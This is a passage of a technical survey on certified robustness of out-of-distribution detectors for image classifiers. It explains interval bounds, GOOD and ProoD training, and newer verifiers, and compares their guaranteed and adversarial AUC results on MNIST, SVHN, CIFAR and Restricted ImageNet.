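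This error grows with depth because each layer starts from a box that is already too large. Suppose every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with constants large enough to keep all neurons active. The first layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, and each result can vary by up to $2\varepsilon$ in either direction. The second layer turns these into $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, which can still vary by only $2\varepsilon$. The interval limits allow $4\varepsilon$ because interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation. Every further pair of layers doubles the ratio between the interval width and the true width, so the limits are 32 times too wide after ten layers and 512 times after eighteen.

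Bounding two logits separately can loosen the limit on their difference, but this is easy to avoid. Suppose the two logits in the worked example are $3h_1$ and $h_1 + 3h_2$. Their difference is still $2h_1 - 3h_2$. Bounded separately, the first is at most 1.5 and the second is at least 0.1, so the limit on the difference rises from 1.0 to 1.4. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the weights of the two logits first and bounding the difference directly.

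Training removes much of the remaining inaccuracy. When the loss includes the interval limit, gradient descent lowers that limit, and weights that give a low limit also tend to give an accurate one. Gowal and colleagues checked this on classifiers trained to be robust around normal images. They computed an upper limit on the share of test images that an attacker could get misclassified, first with intervals and then with a much slower solver. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, intervals gave 68.4% and the solver 68.0%. For MNIST at 0.3, they gave 8.2% and 8.1%. The gap was larger for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.9% and the solver 50.0%.

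### From logit differences to a limit on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied interval bounds to outliers in a method called Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD). For each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, they compute an upper bound $D_{kl}$ on the logit difference $f_k - f_l$ over the ball around the outlier. With ten classes there are 100 bounds, ten of which are zero because they compare a class with itself.

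Dividing the softmax formula through by $\exp f_k$ shows that the probability of class $k$ depends only on logit differences. Replacing each difference with its limit gives

$$\max_{z\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(z) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

If ten classes all have $D_{kl} = 1$ against one another, the certified upper bound on the confidence is $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23.2%. If every $D_{kl}$ is 5, the bound rises to 94.3% and is nearly useless. A low bound therefore requires all the logits to stay close together throughout the ball.

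This formula is suitable for testing, but Bitterwolf and colleagues could not use it directly for training because the limits $D_{kl}$ are so large at the start that the computation runs into numerical problems. They instead train with only the largest, $D = \max_{k,l} D_{kl}$, which gives the simpler but weaker limit $e^{D}/K$. For $D = 1$ and ten classes, the limit is 27.2% instead of 23.2%. Both limits reach their minimum of $1/K$ when all logits are equal throughout the ball.

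### The training loss and its slow start

Even the single number $D$ can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, and adding it directly would drown out the classification task. GOOD uses a damped version instead:

$$L(z;\varepsilon) = \log\!\Big(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\Big).$$

When $D$ is 1,000, this loss is only 13.1, and reducing $D$ by one unit lowers the loss by 0.002. When $D$ is 1, reducing it to zero lowers the loss by 0.41. Outliers with very loose bounds therefore have little influence on the weights compared with those whose bounds are almost tight enough for a useful certificate. For small $D$, the loss is close to $D^2/2$, which pushes all the logits toward the same value.

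GOOD minimizes the usual classification loss on normal images plus a weight $\kappa$ times the average of $L$ over the training outliers. Unlike ACET, GOOD doesn't need to search for perturbed images, because the interval calculation covers the entire ball.

Damping alone does not stabilize training. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, introducing the full outlier loss all at once made the network give uniform predictions for every input, including normal images, and it never recovered. A constant output has perfectly tight bounds, so it easily satisfies the outlier loss.

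The remedy is to start with a small or zero radius and raise it slowly, as Gowal and colleagues had done for normal images. For MNIST, the radius increased from zero to 0.3 between the 10th and 130th of 420 passes over the normal data. For the two harder datasets, Bitterwolf and colleagues started from an already trained network and made 900 passes. The radius reached its final value after 204 passes, and $\kappa$ reached its final value after 298. They drew the outliers from a set of 50 million web pictures, so most appeared only about once.

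### Exempting outliers that resemble normal data

Some of the web pictures show CIFAR-10 classes, so the two aims of the training can conflict. A network cannot be confident about a normal picture of a truck and also have low confidence everywhere around an almost identical "outlier". If training enforces low confidence around the outlier, confidence also falls on the normal image.

GOOD therefore has a quantile version, which sorts the outliers in each batch by their worst-case loss $L(z;\varepsilon)$ and applies that loss only to a chosen fraction with the lowest values. The remaining outliers get $L(z;0)$, which penalizes high confidence at the image itself but not around it. The number in a network's name is the percentage of outliers that receive the worst-case loss. With 128 outliers in a batch, GOOD80 applies it to 102 and GOOD100 to all of them. GOOD0 applies it to none, so it is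 a variant of outlier exposure.

The exempted images for CIFAR-10 include some that show CIFAR-10 classes. For MNIST they tend to be darker images, and for SVHN, images with fewer objects. ATOM deals with the same problem by leaving the most normal-looking outliers out of training, whereas GOOD trains on them with a weaker requirement.

### Near-perfect certificates for house numbers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested GOOD at the same radii as ACET (0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10), again on collections that supplied no training outliers. They attacked at most 1,000 images from each collection but computed certificates for the full test sets.

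| Normal data and network | Accuracy | Test outliers | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD100 | 98.7% | FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, GOOD100 | 98.7% | EMNIST Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| MNIST, GOOD100 | 98.7% | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, GOOD100 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN, GOOD100 | 96.3% | LSUN Classroom | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
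| SVHN, GOOD100 | 96.3% | Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | 90.1% | LSUN Classroom | 93.3% | 66.9% | 55.2% |

The results are best for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The certified upper limit on confidence averages 14.5% for CIFAR-10 photographs, while confidence on house numbers averages 91.5%. No attack within a radius of 0.03, or about seven and a half brightness levels, can bring the AUC on the CIFAR-10 photographs below 98.1%. For CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC is 97.3%. House numbers look different from nearly all other photographs, so low confidence on outliers rarely conflicts with high confidence on house numbers. Smooth noise is harder, perhaps because house numbers have similar smooth features.

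The certificates depend on the training. GOOD0 has a clean AUC of 100.0% on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, but the average certified limit on its confidence is 100.0% and its guaranteed AUC is zero.

### Letters and digits

GOOD100 separates unperturbed handwritten letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, although its training data contained no letters. Its average confidence is 27.1% on letters and 98.4% on digits, whereas a network trained with outlier exposure averages 87.9% on letters. Among the letters, GOOD100's average confidence is highest for "i" and "l", which often look like a one. But it is low for "o", which people easily mistake for a zero, so the network does not use quite the same features as a human reader.

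Very little of this success carries over to the perturbation balls. The guaranteed AUC is 3.3%, because the certified upper limit on confidence for a letter averages 99.2%, which is higher than the average confidence on a digit. The attack lowered the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst-case AUC is between 3.3% and 53.8%, and even the upper figure is close to chance.

The guaranteed AUC is also low, at 1.8%, on Omniglot, a collection of hand-drawn characters from many alphabets. But it is 99.3% on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in published fonts. The low confidence limits on web pictures thus carried over to printed letters but not to handwritten characters. Some of this failure probably reflects a real vulnerability to attack and not just a loose proof, because handwriting shares its thin strokes with the digits and a radius of 0.3 gives an attacker a lot of room to alter them.

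### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 shows what the quantile is for. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 outliers at a radius of 0.01.

| Network | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
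| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

As the worst-case loss covers more of the outliers, the guarantee improves and ordinary detection gets worse. GOOD100 has the highest guaranteed AUC, but its clean AUC of 70.0% is far below the 84.3% of a plain classifier trained without outliers. Classification accuracy hardly changes, but average confidence on normal images falls from 81.0% for GOOD0 to 64.1% for GOOD80 and 55.6% for GOOD90. Confidence becomes so low that the score no longer separates normal images from outliers well.

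Bitterwolf and colleagues regard GOOD80 as arguably the best compromise, but its guarantee is weak. On CIFAR-100, the certified upper limit on its confidence averages 64.4%, about the same as its average confidence on normal images, and its guaranteed AUC of 42.3% is worse than random guessing. GOOD80 is still provably better in the worst case than outlier exposure, whose AUC fell to 11.0% under an actual attack at the same radius.

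Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that certified defences cannot yet compete with adversarially trained networks at a perturbation size of 8/255. At 0.01, ACET's adversarial AUC of 74.5% is higher than GOOD80's 48.2%, but ACET has no certificate, so its true worst-case AUC could be lower.

Attacks on the GOOD80 network show why the certificate is useful. When Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released network on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, they lowered its AUC only to 63.9%, whereas the original attack had lowered it to 48.2%. Anyone who had seen only the later result would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least about 15 points. The guaranteed AUC was nearly the same in both studies, at 42.5% and 42.3%, and the small difference came from the choice of test images.

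### The accuracy cost of certifying normal images

GOOD's networks classify about as well as ordinary networks of the same design. GOOD100 is 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network on MNIST and 0.8 points more accurate on SVHN, and GOOD80 matches the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Certifying the correct class around normal images has usually reduced accuracy much more. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' network, certified at a radius of only 1/255, misclassified 84.0% of unperturbed images, compared with 48.8% for an ordinary network.

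Certified training has improved since then. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which combines the interval loss with training the network to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives for the clean ones. The table compares accuracy on unperturbed images.

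| Task | Certificate around | Network | Radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal images | AD-CERT | 0.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Outliers | GOOD100 | 0.3 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | Normal images | Interval training, 2018 | 0.01 | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Outliers | GOOD100 | 0.03 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal images | Interval training, 2018 | 2/255 | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal images | AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% |
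| CIFAR-10 | Normal images | AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outliers | GOOD80 | 0.01 | 90.1% |

Certifying only the outliers no longer has any advantage on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gap is still 11 points, although GOOD80's radius is slightly larger than 2/255. The highest accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for a certified network at 2/255 is 81.6%, from another method. Network designs and training data differ between these studies, but the 2026 study also found a gap between networks with the same architecture. Its AD-CERT networks were 9.5 points less accurate than their teachers at 2/255 and 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255.

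Certifying the prediction on a normal image requires the correct class to score higher than every other class throughout the ball. The network must therefore respond strongly to differences between classes but hardly at all to changes inside each ball, which is hard on CIFAR-10, where the features that separate a cat from a dog may be subtle. Certifying low confidence around an outlier only requires the output to stay almost uniform throughout the ball.

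A ReLU network can produce a uniform output by switching neurons off. If the upper bound on a neuron's weighted sum is negative, the bounds on its output are both zero. When this happens to a whole layer, the looseness in the bounds from earlier layers disappears and the logits stay constant. The GOOD networks for MNIST seem to work largely this way, which would explain the zero gradients that hampered attacks on them. Around uniform noise, their certified upper bound on confidence is 10.0%, the lowest possible value for ten classes.

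As with ACET, the network can also keep relying on fragile features to classify normal images, so an attacker may still be able to change its predictions on those images. GOOD reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because it provides no robustness guarantee for normal inputs.

### Tighter limits for existing detectors

If interval limits are loose, a tighter proof method might certify detectors that were not trained to be certifiable. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, using Lagrangian duality. Finding the highest confidence in a ball is a maximisation problem with one constraint per layer, which is that the layer's output must match what the layer computes from its input. The method drops these constraints and adds a term to the objective for each mismatch. Every choice of these terms gives a valid upper limit, and the problem splits into smaller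 ones that can be solved separately. An optimiser then adjusts the terms to make the limit as low as possible.

The tested networks have random components, either uncertain weights or neurons that drop out at random. The method bounds each network's average confidence, and the table compares it with an ordinary bound-propagation method.

| Network and test outliers | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, new method | Adversarial AUC |
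|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Bayesian network, MNIST against letters | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| The same | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Convolutional network with dropout, MNIST against letters | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| The same | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Largest dropout network, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The new method gives guarantees where bound propagation gave none, and takes an extra 35 to 55 seconds for a typical image. But the radii are very small. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so an attacker who had to save the image in a standard file format could not use it. GOOD80 has a higher guaranteed AUC on the same pair of datasets at ten times the radius. The gaps between the last two columns are wide, and for the small network the adversarial AUC is higher at the larger radius, which suggests the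 attack was far from optimal.

Berrada and colleagues also considered random noise instead of a deliberate attacker. They assumed that each pixel changes by at most 0.04 and that large changes are rare, but did not specify the noise's exact distribution. For a network trained on MNIST with the method of Hein and colleagues, the guaranteed AUC was 5.4% when the proof used only the maximum change. Weakening the threat model by also assuming that large changes are rare raised the guarantee to 23.2%.

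More recent verifiers use linear functions instead of fixed numbers as limits. In the worked example, such a verifier can track the expression $1.5 - x_1 - 5x_2$ and obtain the exact maximum of 0.6. If a neuron may be on or off within the ball, the verifier has to approximate the ReLU with lines above and below it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the α,β-CROWN verifier reduces the error from this approximation. If the first limit is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the box into smaller ones, where the lines fit better, and can process tens of thousands of these at once on a graphics card. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

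Even so, it is unlikely to certify a typical adversarially trained detector. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their seven-layer adversarially trained teachers, and for each teacher it failed to verify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds. These teachers were classifiers attacked around normal images, but ACET also trains on attacked images without controlling any upper limit, so it probably has the same problem.

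Melis and colleagues report that networks trained with tighter limits consistently do worse than those trained with intervals. They say this is likely because tighter limits change less smoothly as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimise. The best recent classifiers combine an interval loss with an adversarial loss during training and use a tight verifier only afterwards. The equivalent for outliers would be to combine GOOD's interval loss with ACET's adversarial loss.

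### Shallow networks and few classes

GOOD is about as accurate as other networks of the same design, but that design limits its accuracy. Because interval bounds loosen with depth, its CIFAR-10 network has only five convolutional layers and a few fully connected ones. The layers are wide to compensate, and the network needs more memory than ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained by Meinke and colleagues classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about five points more than GOOD80.

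The results also depend on the training outliers. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with OpenImages instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, its accuracy was 87.4%. On CIFAR-100 outliers, it had a clean AUC of 76.7% and a guaranteed AUC of 47.1%. On house numbers, the guaranteed AUC was 43.4% and the adversarial AUC was 76.8%. This gap means that, even after training, the interval bounds can be very loose or the attacks weak.

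More classes make the task harder. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 logit differences between distinct classes, and the training loss depends on the one with the highest upper bound. Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 settings, but accuracy stayed below 25%. Their own method, ProoD, only has to bound its discriminator's single output, so the classifier can be as deep as its task requires.

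## A separate certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD needs certified bounds around outliers for the same network that classifies normal images, which keeps that network shallow. ProoD needs these bounds only for its small discriminator.

### The joint output and its limit

Let $p_f(y|x)$ be the classifier's softmax output and $q(x)$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is normal. ProoD's final class probabilities are

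$$p(y\,|\,x) = q(x)\,p_f(y\,|\,x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

The second term reflects the assumption that an outlier carries no information about the classes, so each class gets $1/K$. If the classifier is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog and the discriminator's estimate is 0.9, the final confidence with ten classes is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 86.5%. CCU's formula has the same form, with $q = p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{out}})$. ProoD replaces the two Gaussian mixtures with a trained network. The network can separate photographs better, and interval arithmetic can bound its output.

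The limit on the confidence follows from the fact that no class probability exceeds 1. Setting $p_f(y|z) = 1$ gives, for every image $z$,

$$p(y\,|\,z) \;\le\; q(z) + \frac{1-q(z)}{K} \;=\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(z) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

The right-hand side rises with $q(z)$, so over a ball around an outlier $x$ it is largest where $q$ is largest:

$$\max_{z\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{Conf}(z) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{z\in B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)} q(z) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

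With ten classes and $q$ at most 0.2, the final confidence is at most $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$. An attacker who makes the classifier 100% confident still cannot raise the final confidence above 28%. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit $\bar g$ on the discriminator's raw output $g$, so $1/(1+e^{-\bar g})$ is an upper limit on $q$. For example, $\bar g = -1.39$ gives a limit of about 0.2.

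The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it can have any design. This is useful because, according to *Position* (2025), bound-propagation methods could handle only a narrow range of architectures until very recently.

Each network compensates for weaknesses in the other. A classifier trained with outlier exposure assigns low confidence to most unaltered outliers, so the final confidence stays low even where the discriminator's estimate is too high. If $q$ is 0.6 and the classifier's confidence is 15%, the final confidence is 13%. An attack can raise the classifier's confidence, but the discriminator still limits the final confidence.

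### Training the two networks

The discriminator comes first. With normal images $x_r$ and training outliers $z_s$, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_s)}\big).$$

This is the usual loss for a two-class problem, except that for each outlier it uses $\bar g$, the upper bound on $g$ over the whole ball around that outlier. An outlier's loss is 2.13 when $\bar g = 2$ and 0.22 when $\bar g = -1.39$. For normal images the loss uses the ordinary output $g$, so it does not train the discriminator to be robust around them.

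Meinke and colleagues found that training was much more stable when they bounded this single output than when they bounded GOOD's many logit differences. They still raised the radius slowly, from zero to 0.01 over the first 300 of 1,000 passes through the CIFAR data, though they report that 100 passes would have been enough. The discriminator has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for a GOOD network. Training it took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card for CIFAR and 44 hours for Restricted ImageNet.

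The second stage keeps the discriminator fixed and trains the classifier, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for Restricted ImageNet. It applies the outlier exposure loss to the joint probabilities $p(y|x)$ instead of the classifier's own. Because $q$ multiplies the classifier's output, outliers that the discriminator already rejects, with $q$ near zero, have almost no effect on the classifier's weights. The certificates remain valid after this stage because they depend only on the discriminator.

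Accuracy survives too. As in CCU, the joint formula never changes the predicted class, and no interval limit restricts how the classifier reaches it.

### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to normal images and worst-case outliers, as if half of all inputs were attacked outliers. This makes $q$ low even on many normal images. Before training the classifier, Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's raw output, which multiplies the odds $q/(1-q)$ by $e^\Delta$. If the discriminator were perfect, $\Delta = 3$ would correspond to assuming about 20 normal inputs per outlier instead of one.

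A shift raises both the final confidence on normal images and the certified limits on outliers. The next table shows invented cases with ten classes. In the first pair, the outlier's $q$ has a certified maximum of 0.2 before the shift, while the normal image has $q = 0.5$. In the second pair, the outlier is unaltered, but the discriminator wrongly gives it a higher $q$ than the normal image, 0.6 compared with 0.1. The classifier is 95% confident on both normal images and 30% confident on the unaltered outlier.

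| Shift $\Delta$ | Pair 1: certified limit on outlier | Pair 1: normal image | Pair 2: unaltered outlier | Pair 2: normal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 52.5% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 85.1% | 91.0% | 29.4% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 30.0% | 93.1% |

Without a shift, the guarantee holds for the first pair, but the discriminator's error makes ordinary detection fail on the second. With a shift of 6, the classifier outweighs the discriminator and corrects its error, but the certified limit on the first outlier now exceeds the normal image's score. A shift of 3 gets both pairs right. As $\Delta$ grows further, $q$ approaches 1 everywhere and ProoD becomes plain outlier exposure, with no useful guarantee.

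This is also why the shift cannot be learned during training. The loss on normal images always falls as their confidence rises, so the optimiser would learn a large $\Delta$ and the guarantee would be lost. Meinke and colleagues instead trained a classifier for each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and tested them on images from the same source as the training outliers. They chose the classifier with the highest guaranteed AUC among those with a higher clean AUC than outlier exposure. If there were none, they chose the one with the highest clean AUC. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet.

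### Results on three datasets

The radius is 0.01 throughout, and the CIFAR networks used OpenImages as training outliers.

| Normal data and accuracy | Test outliers | Clean AUC, outlier exposure | Clean AUC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94.99% | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 94.99% | SVHN | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
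| CIFAR-10, 94.99% | LSUN Classroom | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 77.16% | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 77.16% | SVHN | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 97.25% | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 97.25% | FGVC Aircraft | 99.7% | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |

The guarantee barely reduces ordinary performance. ProoD's accuracy is within 0.2 points of that of networks trained with outlier exposure alone, which classified 94.91%, 77.25% and 97.10% of normal images correctly on the respective datasets. ProoD loses at most 1.3 points of clean AUC in the table. The retrained GOOD80 network's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 images was one point higher than ProoD's, but its clean AUC was 13 points lower and its accuracy almost eight points lower.

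On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC for house numbers, classrooms and CIFAR-100 images is higher than the measured adversarial AUC of two adversarially trained networks, the retrained ATOM and ACET. For smooth noise, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is 38.2%, which is lower than the adversarial AUCs of ATOM (73.2%) and ACET (40.2%).

Results also vary little between training runs. Meinke and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 version five times, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. The guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 images averaged 42.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the clean AUC averaged 96.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1.

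The guarantees are much weaker when CIFAR-100 is the normal data. One reason is that the discriminator alone separates unaltered CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of only 56.1%, perhaps because a hundred classes cover so many kinds of picture. The classifier is probably another reason. The certificate assumes that the classifier is 100% confident on an attacked outlier but uses its actual confidence on a normal image, which tends to be lower on a task where the classifier makes more mistakes.

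Restricted ImageNet's photographs are much larger than CIFAR's, but telling animals from aircraft is easier, and the discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUC of 89.3% on that task. Flowers are harder to distinguish from the normal data, which Meinke and colleagues attribute to the normal data containing photographs of insects sitting on flowers.

### A guaranteed AUC below 50%

A guaranteed AUC of 46.1% means that in at least 46.1% of random pairs of a normal image and an outlier, the normal image scores higher than anything an attacker can make from the outlier within the radius. The proof doesn't settle the other pairs, so a guarantee below 50% doesn't by itself show that the detector is worse than guessing. But the attack brought ProoD's AUC down to 46.8%, so the detector ranks fewer than half of the pairs correctly when an attacker alters every outlier. Random guessing would do better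 against that attacker, and much better when CIFAR-100 is the normal data.

A coin, however, cannot detect unaltered outliers, so the useful comparison is with outlier exposure, whose AUC on CIFAR-100 images is 91.1% without an attack and at most 0.9% with one. If an attacker alters only some of the outliers, the overall AUC is the average of the clean and attacked values, weighted by the share of outliers in each group. Outlier exposure's AUC is 1.3 points higher when nobody attacks, but ProoD's is provably higher once the attacker alters about 3% of the outliers. But ProoD's guarantee is far less useful with a fixed threshold.

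### Tight bounds and larger discriminators

On CIFAR-100 images, the guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by only 0.7 points, so a more powerful verifier could raise the guarantee by at most that much. The guarantee is low because of how the networks actually behave, not because interval arithmetic gives loose bounds.

The gap is small because training on $\bar g$ makes the interval bounds on the discriminator tight, and because the assumption of a fully confident classifier is fairly realistic. A classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure is so easy to attack that its confidence near an outlier can approach 100%. GOOD's retrained network had wider gaps. Meinke and colleagues think GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker has to raise the confidence in what is essentially a random class.

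Since the bounds are tight, a higher guarantee requires a better discriminator. Used alone on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the discriminator has a clean AUC of only 62.9% and a guaranteed AUC of only 57.1%. To test whether a larger network would help, Meinke and colleagues trained ten discriminators with five to eight layers and different widths, using a shorter schedule and 80 Million Tiny Images. The guaranteed AUC showed no dependence on size, and most differences were small.

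They don't explain why. Interval bounds tend to loosen with depth, so training may have to restrict a deeper network more, which would cancel the benefit of its extra capacity. Overlap between the training outliers and the normal classes could also limit all ten networks, whatever their size. The experiment covers only modest networks, so it doesn't rule out gains from a different design or training method.

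### Certifying an existing classifier

Someone who already has a trained classifier can try to certify it as it stands. The dual method of Berrada and colleagues does this, but its guarantees for photographs hold only at a tenth of ProoD's radius. It is also slow, with a median time of about seven minutes per image for the largest of their CIFAR-10 networks.

The method also scales poorly with the number of classes. Its last step finds the highest class probability exactly by trying every combination of logits, with each logit at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which a cluster of processors can check in milliseconds. A hundred classes would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$, so the method would need a different and probably looser final step. A discriminator with one output doesn't need this search.

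It is also unclear how well the method works on adversarially trained detectors. Meinke and colleagues describe the networks it certified as ACET models, but Berrada and colleagues say the only network they trained with outliers used CEDA, which does not perturb the outliers.

Meinke and colleagues combined their certified discriminators with classifiers trained separately using outlier exposure. This leaves the classifier's weights and accuracy unchanged, and the clean AUCs were almost identical to those of outlier exposure alone. The guaranteed AUCs were lower than when the classifier was trained through the joint output, with 44.7% versus 46.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The gap was wider on Restricted ImageNet, at 50.1% versus 57.5% for flowers and 59.7% versus 67.4% for aircraft.

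Both versions use the same discriminator and shift, so their certified limits on the outliers are identical. The advantage of joint training must therefore come from higher scores on normal images. When $q$ lowers the joint probability of the correct class, the jointly trained classifier can partly compensate by becoming more confident. If a deployed system would be expensive to retrain, the separate version provides most of the guarantee and requires training only one small network.

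Existing detectors also face changes outside a small $l_\infty$ ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can change many pixel values by large amounts. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a verifier called Vood for rotation and changes in lighting. It needs only the detector's outputs and relies on a limit on how fast the score can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. If a score changes by at most 0.02 per degree and equals 0.30 at two angles five degrees apart, it cannot exceed 0.35 between them.

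Vood estimates this constant statistically and adds a safety factor. If the estimate is too low, the resulting limit may be wrong, so the guarantee is weaker than an interval certificate, which does not need this estimate. However, Vood applies to many detectors that interval methods cannot handle.

### Combining the discriminator with a robust classifier

ProoD's ordinary classifier is as vulnerable as any other to adversarial attacks on in-distribution images. The discriminator can also work with an adversarially trained classifier instead. Meinke and colleagues tried this with a published ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, whose accuracy is 87.35% on unaltered images and 58.5% under attacks of size 8/255. They did not retrain the classifier, and they kept the shift of 3.

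| Detector | Test outliers | Clean AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 0.0% | 75.3% |
| With discriminator | CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 14.3% | 75.6% |
| Robust classifier alone | SVHN | 90.0% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| With discriminator | SVHN | 90.4% | 17.9% | 84.5% |

The discriminator slightly improved nearly every result and added a guarantee, but the guarantee was much lower than ProoD's usual 46.1%. The certified limits on the outliers' scores are the same as before because they don't depend on the classifier, so the guarantee must be lower because the normal images have lower scores. This makes sense, since adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident.

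The attacks, in contrast, did far less damage than they do to the usual ProoD network, and the gap between the guaranteed result and the result under attack grew from 0.7 to 61.3 points. Part of this gap is probably due to a loose proof, which is still based on the assumption that an attacker can make the classifier 100% confident. That is realistic for an ordinary network but much less so for one trained to resist such attacks. Including the classifier's robustness in the guarantee would require proving a limit on its confidence too, which the separate discriminator was meant to avoid.

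The better performance under attack comes with a loss of about 7.6 points of accuracy and 6.9 points of clean AUC on CIFAR-100 images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely attacks are and whether an attacker would also target normal inputs.

### Successors

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) builds on ProoD. Its method, DISTRO, keeps the discriminator but changes the classifier's input. It adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise in a single step with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes before classification.

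When CIFAR-10 images were attacked at a radius of 2/255, DISTRO's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. At 8/255, DISTRO's accuracy was 27.1% and ProoD's was 0.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 95.5%.

The evidence for outlier detection is mixed. Franco and colleagues first compared the methods using the networks that Meinke and colleagues had released, then retrained both with a small set of 50,000 training outliers. The AUCs below are averages over several outlier collections, and both the attacks and the guarantees use a radius of 0.01.

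| Normal data and networks | Adversarial AUC: ProoD, DISTRO | Guaranteed AUC: ProoD, DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, released | 64.2%, 83.2% | 59.6%, 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 64.6%, 71.7% | 63.4%, 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, released | 43.8%, 62.8% | 37.7%, 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 49.2%, 51.9% | 37.7%, 29.7% |

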